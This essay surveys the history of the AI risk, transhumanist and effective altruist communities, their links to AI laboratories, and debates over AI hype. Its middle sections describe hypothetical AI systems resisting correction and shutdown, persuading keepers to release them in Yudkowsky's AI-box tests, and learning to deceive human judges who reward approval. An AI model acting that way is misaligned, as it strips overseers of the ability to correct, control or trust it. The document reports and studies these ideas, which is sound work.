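# AI Risk and Transhumanist Communities, and the Role of Hype in AI Funding

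## Who are the AI risk and transhumanist communities, and what is hype?

The AI risk community is a loose network of researchers, writers, donors and organisations who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, and who work to prevent one. Several of its founders came out of transhumanism, an older movement that seeks to use technology to free people from biological limits. Both communities were small for a long time, and most academics paid them little attention. Their ideas now circulate inside the companies that build AI and among the politicians who regulate it. So much money has gone into AI that critics ask how much of it rests on hype. The groups share members and vocabulary, and outsiders often mistake them for a single movement.

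### Transhumanists and singularitarians

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley. Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) dates it to a 1927 book, but the passage it quotes is from a 1957 essay. The modern movement formed in California around Max More, who had emigrated from Britain and changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving. According to Bostrom, More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its present sense. The introduction to *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010) lists More's 1990 essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" among the movement's basic texts. Bostrom himself founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 with David Pearce, a fellow philosopher, partly to rid the movement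 of a reputation for cultishness. The association is now called Humanity+, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism*.

Extropianism was More's version of transhumanism, optimistic and at first openly libertarian. He and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Its principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", a free-market phrase that More later replaced with "open society". Not every transhumanist wanted the label. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, a message to the extropians' mailing list from about 1997, Bostrom asked for a general term covering people who thought alike "whether more specifically we are extropians or not". Transhumanists were also divided politically. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, by the sociologist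 James Hughes, distinguishes the libertarians from the liberal democrats of the World Transhumanist Association and from a radical democratic wing. Hughes complains that the libertarians had little interest in solidarity between enhanced and ordinary people.

Singularitarianism is narrower and starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Singularitarians expect such an abrupt break, "the singularity", and want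 to make it go well.

Singularitarians, by definition, want the singularity to happen. Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian", but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, asked him for it and defined it "to involve activism", in a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum. Yudkowsky then set out the movement's beliefs in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). Others use the word more loosely. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* (2013) notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil called himself a singularitarian without adopting Yudkowsky's principles. Many transhumanists never became singularitarians. When Bostrom surveyed the transhumanist movement in 2005, some members thought a singularity likely and others expected no sudden change from AI.

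*LIST: Singularitarians*, the notice that opened the early singularitarians' mailing list in March 1999, said they wanted the singularity "as fast as possible". *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky's programme from the same period, set a target date of 2010 and explained why 2005 would be better. In July 2000 he and others set up the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky later changed his mind about haste and became the best-known advocate of the view that a superhuman machine built with present methods would probably kill everyone.

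### The argument about risk

He could make that reversal without changing his estimate of what machines could do. The arguments for danger and for paradise share the premise that AI will become far more capable than people, but they differ on what happens next.

The basic argument for AI risk begins with engineers building a system that is better than people at the things that give people power, such as science, planning, persuasion and writing software. The system acts on whatever goals its training produced, and its makers cannot be sure those are the goals they intended. For almost any goal, it helps to have more resources and to avoid being switched off. A system with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist correction, and it may succeed if it is more capable than the people overseeing it. People would then lose control of their future and might die, even without any malice from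 the system.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces this worry to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine". In Bostrom's better-known thought experiment of 2003, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The steps most open to dispute are that training would leave a capable system with goals that bad, and that people wouldn't get the chance to notice and fix smaller failures first. Specialists dispute these steps too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews about catastrophe with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Takeover by a misaligned system was the traditional main threat, but the interviewer found more dissent about it than expected.

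Two terms common in this argument mean different things to different people. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though some people require all tasks, some require only those with economic value, and many use the term for anything up to and beyond the level of the best human experts. A claim that AGI is near, or here, therefore means little unless the speaker defines the term. The other term, p(doom), is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One person who answers 10 per cent may mean extinction this century, while another may mean any permanent loss of human control, assuming somebody builds AGI. The figure shows roughly how worried someone is, but it is not a measurement, and comparing two people's figures is risky unless both answered the same question.

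### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety

The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009, and related blogs. Its members try to reason better by correcting their own biases and putting probabilities on their beliefs. Many of them came to AI risk through Yudkowsky's essays or his long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The community is directly linked to the extropians through the economist Robin Hanson, who was a regular on their mailing list in the 1990s and on whose blog Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong. But its subject is reasoning, and a person can be a rationalist in this sense without caring about life extension or expecting a singularity.

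Effective altruism (EA) has different roots. It is a movement that seeks the ways of doing good that achieve most per unit of money or effort, and it took shape at Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the pledge organisation Giving What We Can in 2009. Its early causes were things like malaria nets and deworming. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI later joined its top concerns, and observes that effective altruists are a small part of global health work but dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up so early. (Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close ties to the movement.)

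Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) presents the case for it to general readers. Supporters argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even slightly reducing the chance of extinction could matter more than almost anything else a donor could fund. Opponents respond that this excuses neglecting people who are suffering today. Many effective altruists prefer to fund health or animal welfare. People can also worry about AI without accepting longtermism, because if a catastrophe is likely within twenty years, most of its victims would be people already alive.

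The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) have merged into one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The journalism site Talking Points Memo groups them even more closely, coining the term "REL nexus" for rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, whom it finds both among the developers of AI and among those warning about it. Both descriptions are partly right about the social ties, but they are a poorer fit for people such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was a mainstream AI researcher when he founded a safety centre at Berkeley in 2016.

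People disagree even about what "safety" covers. One could define the field as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in the field tend to describe their aim more narrowly, as preventing catastrophes from future systems. That leaves out a great deal of harm.

### The camps that disagree

AI ethics researchers work on much of the harm that this leaves out, and they reject the framing of the risk argument. They study damage that existing systems already do, including discrimination by hiring software and welfare systems, surveillance, and the treatment of workers. Wang shows how much the two ideas of safety can differ by comparing two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for audits and protection against bias. California's bill SB 1047, which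 the governor vetoed in 2024, aimed to prevent incidents causing mass casualties or great financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. This technical difference reflects a political question about who is at risk. At the British AI safety summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a deepfake made by an abusive partner was not "existential" for the woman it depicted.

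The ethics researchers object partly because money and legislative time devoted to a hypothetical AI takeover are not available for people whom a benefits algorithm has wrongly cut off. Safety researchers reply that governments can do both. They are right in principle, but this doesn't settle which problem a committee should take up when it has time for only one.

Accelerationists also have high expectations of AI but reject the fear of it, so they want companies to build faster and governments not to interfere. Their best-known text is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in 2023. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) reads it as cyberlibertarianism, the belief that technology and free markets bring freedom and that democratic regulation obstructs them. He treats longtermism as another strand of the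 same programme. This is hard to reconcile with the manifesto, where Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas he is fighting. Longtermists and accelerationists agree that AI may transform civilisation, but many of them oppose each other on whether the state should slow it down, which is the question a legislator has to answer.

### What people mean by hype

"Hype" is an accusation in most of these quarrels, and people use it for at least four different things.

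People sometimes use "hype" to mean a false claim. Some writers, for example, apply the word to the company Theranos, which said it could run many diagnostic tests on a single drop of blood. The philosopher Kristen Intemann, in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022), thinks "fraud" is the better word, because the company fabricated claims about what its technology could do.

More often they mean an exaggerated claim about work that may itself be sound. Intemann's example is a 2016 newspaper story about stem cells given to stroke patients, with a headline about "stunned" researchers and a patient who could walk again. The trial had eighteen patients and tested only whether the treatment was safe, so it could not show that the cells had helped anybody. A report with no false sentences can also mislead by omission, for example if it describes athletes who swear by an injection but leaves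 out the trials in which it did not work.

A sincere but uncertain forecast is a separate case. Every forecast goes beyond the evidence, and investors and governments need forecasts. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about AGI are especially hard to pin down, and calls them "deep hype" because they concern a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now. Some fit that description, but others come with dates. Vinge's thirty-year forecast period ended in 2023, and Yudkowsky's target of 2010 passed without a singularity. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, opens with a clip in which Elon Musk says that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than the next. Anyone can check that forecast, provided that he and his critics agree on what "smarter" means.

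Finally, hype can mean a collective surge of attention and money. *Living Up to the Hype* (Logue and Grimes, 2022) defines it as a shared vision of a possible future around which excitement and expectations grow over time. The launch of ChatGPT is the obvious example. *Ask Me Anything* (2026) cites a figure of 100 million users by February 2023. The political scientist Jascha Bareis told Hendrix that "you cannot hype alone", since journalists, investors and audiences all pass the story on. A technology can later justify the excitement, so the size of the surge is poor evidence that the claims behind it were wrong.

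For judging claims about AI, the most useful definition of hype is promotion that raises expectations of a technology above what the evidence at the time supports. Often people can tell only later whether a claim was hype. The definition deliberately leaves out the speaker's motives because, as Intemann argues, speakers can mislead an audience without intending to and without saying anything strictly false.

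A sincere belief can still work as hype. An investor who hears that a laboratory is two years from AGI responds to both the claim and the speaker's confidence, and real conviction is usually more persuasive than an act. If the evidence did not support that timeline, the investment was still based on an inflated expectation. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a speaker is sincere. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a paper on how human-sounding language feeds AI hype, acknowledges that it is sometimes unclear whether researchers believe what they say, including when they claim that AI systems could threaten humanity's existence.

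Intemann uses "hype" only for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated risks "alarmism", but she does not think that a warning based on thin evidence is always alarmist. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that BPA, a chemical in plastics, had damaged the eggs of her laboratory mice, and she began to warn the public although the evidence about humans was weak. Industry called her an alarmist. Whether she was one depends on how much evidence someone should have before warning the public about a chemical in baby bottles, which is a judgement about values as well as facts. People who warn that AI could cause human extinction rely on similar reasoning. But while BPA's makers gained nothing from warnings that it was dangerous, a warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that AI is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful, so it can impress shareholders as well as frighten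 voters.

Critics make two charges on this basis. The first is that transhumanist belief drives the pursuit of AGI. The best-known version is the TESCREAL thesis of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who treat seven ideologies as one connected bundle. Because profit and rivalry already pushed companies the same way, critics need reason to think that the companies would have acted differently without the belief, which a list of believers in high positions does not provide. The second charge, openly disputed in the autumn of 2026, is that warnings of catastrophe are a way to sell AI. It matters a lot whether critics mean that companies issue warnings in order to sell AI, or only that the warnings help sales whatever the speaker intended.

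## How did these ideas reach the people who build AI?

The ideas reached the AI companies mainly through personal connections. Enthusiasts met on a mailing list in the 1990s, and some of them later set up an institute whose conferences attracted investors and the founders of AI companies. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the laboratories best known for pursuing AGI, all had founders or early investors with ties to this network. These connections are fairly easy to document, but what the newcomers took from them is harder to establish, because several of them argued with the people who had introduced them to the subject.

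### The Extropians' mailing list

In 2005, Bostrom thought that the email list was perhaps the most important thing the Extropy Institute ran, and that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He remembered the programmer Hal Finney as one of the more thoughtful regulars, but said the quality of the postings varied. The group looked eccentric to outsiders. When The Observer (1995) profiled Max More, he suggested that people with brain implants and robot bodies would be like gods, and he proposed privatising the air to address environmental worries.

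Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the extropians mailing list, More recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as a prominent member. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, repeats a Wikipedia roster that includes Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange. It is easy to read too much into such rosters, since a famous subscriber may have posted only twice or come to disagree. The link is solid for Bostrom and Yudkowsky because both went on writing about superhuman machines for decades.

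Most transhumanists were not especially concerned with AI. The World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members by 2005. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), a critic's report on the association's third member survey, noted that 90 per cent of respondents were men and that almost a third expected technology to cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic" social change by 2040. Reynolds concluded that a large minority was happy to promote technologies it expected to do harm, though respondents could have read "cataclysmic" as "enormous".

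Other surveys show how mixed the movement was. Pellissier's *Transhumanists* (2012) described a web poll that drew 818 responses in nine days, mostly from people who wanted longer lives, more intelligence and more freedom. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) had 120 members, of whom 77 per cent belonged to the main Latter-day Saint church and 51 per cent called themselves progressive on cultural politics. Nobody has a list of all transhumanists to sample from, so the percentages apply only to the people who answered.

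Interviewers and ethnographers found the same variety among transhumanists. *The Techno-centred Imagination*, MacFarlane's multi-site ethnography, covers the advocacy of human enhancement, which is much wider than AI. For *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, Jeffrey (2025) interviewed transhumanists and engineers by video in 2021 and 2022. Jeffrey set out to study the movement's influence on AI but had to widen the project because the transhumanists, though they had strong opinions on superintelligence when asked, kept talking about other things. The transhumanists who brought the idea of superhuman machines into the AI industry were a minority who had decided that AI mattered more than implants or life extension.

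### From SL4 to DeepMind

Yudkowsky wanted a forum for that minority, and in the early 2000s he ran a mailing list called SL4. The name meant "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person could discuss calmly. In 2002 he used the list to test a common reply to his worries, that people could lock a dangerous AI in a sealed computer and talk to it only by text. He played the AI, and a list member who was sure of refusing to release it played its keeper. The first two keepers let him out, which is all anyone can conclude from the tests, because he never published the conversations.

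At first, a few supporters funded the Singularity Institute. Its most useful early patron was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who began donating in 2006 and whose foundation eventually gave more than $1 million. Also in 2006, the institute helped to stage the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford, and the summits continued annually until 2012. They brought people who wanted to build AI together in person with people who could fund it.

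DeepMind benefited from this directly. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, had worked for the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to him, and posted on SL4. While working at a neuroscience unit in London, Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer. Both spoke at the 2010 summit, and at a party in Thiel's house Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel reportedly supplied about £1.4 million of the first £2 million for DeepMind, which Hassabis and Legg founded that year with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg shared the institute's ambition and its worry, and said on LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

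Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, became interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's blog posts. He arranged to meet Yudkowsky and became a donor to the institute and an early investor in DeepMind.

With Elon Musk, the worry passed the other way, from someone building AI to an investor. According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, Hassabis convinced Musk in 2012 that AI might be dangerous, and Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to keep watch on it. In a 2014 interview quoted by the sociologist of technology Galanos (2023) in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Musk said he had put money into AI to keep an eye on it, not for the return. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

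### The argument of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 five people met to argue about the strategy of the Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, represented it. The visitors were Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford who now runs Anthropic. They already knew one another, and GiveWell (2012) had compiled notes of a conversation with Amodei, Steinhardt and six others the previous December. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's bad strategy. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements, and the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is 62 pages long.

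MIRI planned to work out the theory of "Friendly AI", a system whose goals stay good for people even as it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky doubted that it would help to give safety results to another group that had nearly finished its machine, because he thought a builder had to design for safety from the start. Amodei asked him whether it would already be unsafe if Google, within ten or twenty years, built a vision system as good as the human visual cortex using statistical learning that nobody could fully inspect. Yudkowsky was basically content to use such a system as a component. He worried more about components that choose actions, and most of all about a system that alters its own code, because one error could permanently change its goals.

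They disagreed most sharply over an example in which programmers build an AI that makes people happy, and it can do this only by making them smile. It passes 10,000 tests, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers the world in smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible because the AI would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile. Amodei thought it would be a "very strangely written" program that combined that understanding with such a crude goal.

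Yudkowsky replied that the AI would know the difference between smiles and happiness. The programmers would have made the mistake of assuming that its behaviour revealed its goal. He added that false beliefs tend to get corrected, because an AI that thinks things fall upwards will keep failing, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal. Amodei still suspected that many potentially world-ending AIs would first misunderstand the world and so never become a threat.

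Amodei also suggested a different way to give a machine human values. The AI would explain the steps it proposed, people would say whether they made sense, and the system would keep drawing on those judgements. Yudkowsky objected to schemes that rely on human supervisors because he thought the AI would manipulate them. In 2017 Amodei and Legg co-wrote a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper that trained AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. Companies later used the method to turn language models into chatbots, so the idea Amodei suggested in 2013 is now ordinary practice. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, since a system that learns to win approval may learn to deceive the people judging it.

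Another dispute was about machines that only answer questions. Amodei and Steinhardt thought such a machine was fairly plausible. Yudkowsky guessed that a system with no goals at all would take fifty years longer to build than Friendly AI, because he expected AIs to help design themselves, which requires goals. Amodei was closer to the truth about the order of events, because companies had chatbots that answered questions in plain English years before AI did much of the work of building AI. But companies now sell the same models as agents that carry out long tasks, which is nearer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

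Near the end, Yudkowsky asked how to describe an agent that pursues a goal but has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off, a problem he could not solve himself. Steinhardt proposed a rule that the agent must always shut down when it receives the signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and Steinhardt agreed.

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Amodei also disagreed about whom to persuade. Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and wanted it to become an academic field the size of string theory. He advised MIRI to talk to people who worked on AI. Yudkowsky believed that he had to solve at least half of a problem before academics would touch it. Amodei disagreed, saying that people were smart enough to do the rest if someone explained in plain English why the problem mattered.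 He and Karnofsky also thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind a safety issue, and Amodei cited NASA's attention to asteroids as an example. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians.

The talks continued that winter. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) summarises a meeting on 16 January. Five days later, according to notes published by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that "cultural distance" was keeping AI researchers away. He said he would start from badly engineered software and the growing reliance on autonomous systems, and ask how to avoid unacceptable errors. Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues took roughly this approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which described safety as preventing accidents in machine learning and used examples such as a cleaning robot.

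The blogger Scott Alexander, himself a prominent rationalist, cites the 2013 meeting as evidence that AI leaders' warnings are sincere. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) writes that the leaders of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. That overstates Amodei's position in 2013. The transcript shows that he took the subject seriously while he was still a biophysicist with no AI company to promote, but he spent much of the meeting doubting Yudkowsky's scenarios. Alexander has better evidence from 2017, when Amodei was working mainly on safety at OpenAI and told a podcast that he worried about getting rival laboratories to cooperate.

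### A book, a conference and two more laboratories

At the October meeting, Muehlhauser mentioned a reading group for the nearly finished draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book, published by a university press in 2014, presented the old mailing-list arguments as an academic monograph by an Oxford professor. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

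Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute with three others earlier in the year. In January 2015 it held a closed conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers from universities and companies, including Hassabis, met people who had been writing about catastrophe. In an open letter from the conference, signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. That mild wording, which was close to Steinhardt's advice, probably helps explain why Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of modern neural networks, signed alongside Bostrom, Musk and Stephen Hawking. Musk gave the institute $10 million within days, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams.

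Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog early in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book and thanked several people for reading drafts, including Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, three of the five who had met in October 2013. That December Altman and Musk launched OpenAI as a non-profit, with Thiel among the backers. Together the backers pledged more than a billion dollars, a total that Galanos's thesis attributes to Musk alone. OpenAI later said that Musk had given less than $45 million.

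Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. He and his sister Daniela later left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, and in 2021 Tallinn led the company's first large investment round, of $124 million. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, joined Anthropic in 2025. By then, friendship and hiring had helped keep the circle together as much as any book had, and organised fellowships have since taken on part of that role.

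The technology came from an academic tradition with no particular interest in the singularity, not from the network. In 2012, Hinton and two students at Toronto, one of them Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, showed how much better large neural networks were at recognising images. The circle around MIRI contributed some founders, early money, and the habit of treating general intelligence as a practical goal and a danger. Grba (2025), an artist and researcher who studies speculation about AI, thinks such outlooks are influential in the field because its core assumptions are so fuzzy and because of opportunism.

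### Famous names and government documents

Most newspaper readers first heard the warning from people outside this circle. In October 2014 Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) arranged statements like these from 2014 to 2018 in a chronology with policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States, and traced how the statements in the press entered the documents.

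Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts". They had real expertise in one field, such as cosmology or business, but the press and politicians treated them as authorities in another, where their knowledge was questionable. People who built AI were mostly missing from the debate, though the roboticist Rodney Brooks did criticise Musk's call to regulate AI. Galanos recommends that governments bring AI experts into policymaking, and that researchers study the new existential risk institutes and the networks behind them.

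*Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018) lists fourteen of those institutes and names Musk, Tallinn, Thiel and Bill Gates among the field's supporters. Galanos's thesis connects Bostrom alone to four such institutes. In a talk, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) also called the data in *Superintelligence* suspicious "in terms of expertise", presumably referring to the book's survey of when experts expected human-level AI. Of the survey's 170 respondents, 115 came from conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, whose participants were more likely than most AI researchers to think AGI worth discussing.

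The fact that a claim appeared in the press before it appeared in a government report does not show that officials acted on it. For example, the White House's 2016 report on AI discussed superintelligence but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

The division between famous outsiders and silent experts was never clean. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, also co-wrote the May 2014 article in which Hawking first raised the alarm, and Galanos's thesis acknowledges Russell's support for Hawking's statements. After 2018 the division broke down. Hinton, an expert on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn that AI might wipe out humanity, and Bengio, another expert in the field, gave similar warnings.

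In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos treats Hinton's new role as part of a contest between research traditions over what "AI" means and who may speak for it. That may well explain why Hinton's warning gained authority when it did, but it doesn't show whether the warning is right. Expertise doesn't settle that question, since LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he is not worried. Training neural networks also teaches a person little about how governments would handle a dangerous one.

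Politicians did start to hear from AI experts, as Galanos had advised. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, about the "risk of extinction from AI". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, soon echoed it in a speech to the European Parliament.

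## How does the AI safety community make and spread its ideas?

The AI safety community recruits people and produces research through the same institutions. A student who joins a reading group can be posting research on an online forum a year later, for the next group to read. Supporters think this is a good way to staff a young field quickly. Critics worry that people who learn, work and live together stop noticing the mistakes they share.

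### An epistemic culture

An epistemic culture is the set of shared practices by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea in the 1990s by comparing high-energy physics with molecular biology. She argued that the sciences have no single method, because they differ in their tools, their reasoning and what they accept as evidence. The term is neutral, since every field has an epistemic culture. It suits AI safety because much of the field concerns machines that do not exist yet, and its members have had to work out what could count as evidence about them.

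Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton applied the term to AI safety in their 2024 study. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that they began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, to find out who did AI safety work. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. The AI safety community went on to grow, but Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community disappeared within a year. They answered that it would still help explain how AI hype cycles work.

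The study examines four areas where this culture forms: online community-building, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Community-building covers web forums, where newcomers can read and reply to established researchers, and career advice, which steers them towards jobs. Much of the research also appears on the forums, without review by outside experts. Ahmed said people build on one another's posts very quickly because they consider the problem urgent.

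Forecasters put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of human-level AI. In 2024, according to figures collected in *Big Picture AI Safety*, the median date was 2031 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2032 on the prediction market Manifold, but 2047 in a survey with 1,714 responses by the research group AI Impacts. The questions were not identical, but a newcomer who relied on the two websites had much more reason to feel urgency than one who relied on the survey.

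Prize competitions pay people to work on a question that a donor has chosen. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, ran a contest about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy wanted arguments that could change its own views, and it received 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a forecasting tournament about existential risk. Contests like this invite dissent, but the donor still picks the winners.

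The study's main claim is that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon is a research result, but it also gives people a reason to change career. Some of those who do then write papers, enter contests and make their own forecasts, which attract others.

This is a convincing account of how the community keeps going, but it cannot show whether its beliefs are wrong, since medical researchers also recruit students and give prizes. The study also started with a fund run by an effective altruist, so it was likely to find effective altruists. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the fund's recipients were computer science professors who used the money to take a semester off teaching and saw it as just another grant. Others told Ahmed that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. She was interested in how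 such people get drawn in, but their remarks also suggest that taking the money or going to the parties is weak evidence of what somebody believes.

### One newcomer's path

Ahmed and her co-authors open their paper with an imaginary computer science student at an American university who is interested in the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. She ends up working at a company that builds large language models and reads safety research on the forums in her spare time. Ahmed and her co-authors say many people take a similar path, and current programmes show what each step involves.

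Her group's reading list would probably include Bostrom, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and a book by William MacAskill, since Ahmed describes these as the community's canon. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post by someone inside the community, complains that reading group members may skim the texts and come away believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Organisers also have a reason to care more about numbers than understanding. *Now What?*, a post on LessWrong, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that a person who brings in two others has done more good than one who just does the work. The post points out that if everyone followed that advice, nobody would be left to do the research.

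She might then take advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, and apply for a fellowship. One of the main fellowships is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which offers a stipend of $19,200, computing worth $24,000, and free housing and food. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, who come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several non-profits. *Apply to MATS 9.0* describes a twelve-week programme with offices in Berkeley and London, and fellows who do well can apply for another six to twelve months of funding. About 80 per cent of applicants for this extension in recent cohorts got it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Transformer reported that applications to the programme had risen about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's.

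A newcomer on a fellowship would write a paper and post it on a preprint server, where researchers share work before peer review, and perhaps on LessWrong too. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. Applicants need "significant trust" from existing members, which they can earn by posting good work on LessWrong, and the moderators say that a job in AI alignment is not enough. Newcomers can therefore earn a reputation without a doctorate, but existing members decide whether they have earned it.

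Most fellows stay in the field. The programme had 527 alumni by May 2026, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* reported that 80 per cent of those from before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. A tenth had co-founded a start-up in the field. MATS now says that 75 per cent of everyone who finished before 2026 works in AI safety or security. More than 200 alumni had gone to a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR.

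These rates are high, but people who apply to MATS already want such careers, so many would have found one anyway. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey answered by 123 alumni, warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and that alumni's opinions of the programme's effect on them are not a controlled estimate. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

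For autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to start new AI safety organisations or do "field-building", which EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines as work to grow, shape or improve AI safety "as an intellectual community". Some fellows are therefore training to recruit the next ones, which makes the loop that Ahmed and her colleagues described an open policy.

### Who joins

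The effective altruism movement's own 2024 survey had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Men made up 68.8 per cent of respondents and women 26.3 per cent. Many had attended top universities, most leaned to the political left, and their average age was rising as the share of students fell. The group was lopsided, though less so than the transhumanists who answered the 2008 survey. These figures are only a rough guide to the AI safety community, because it only partly overlaps with effective altruism.

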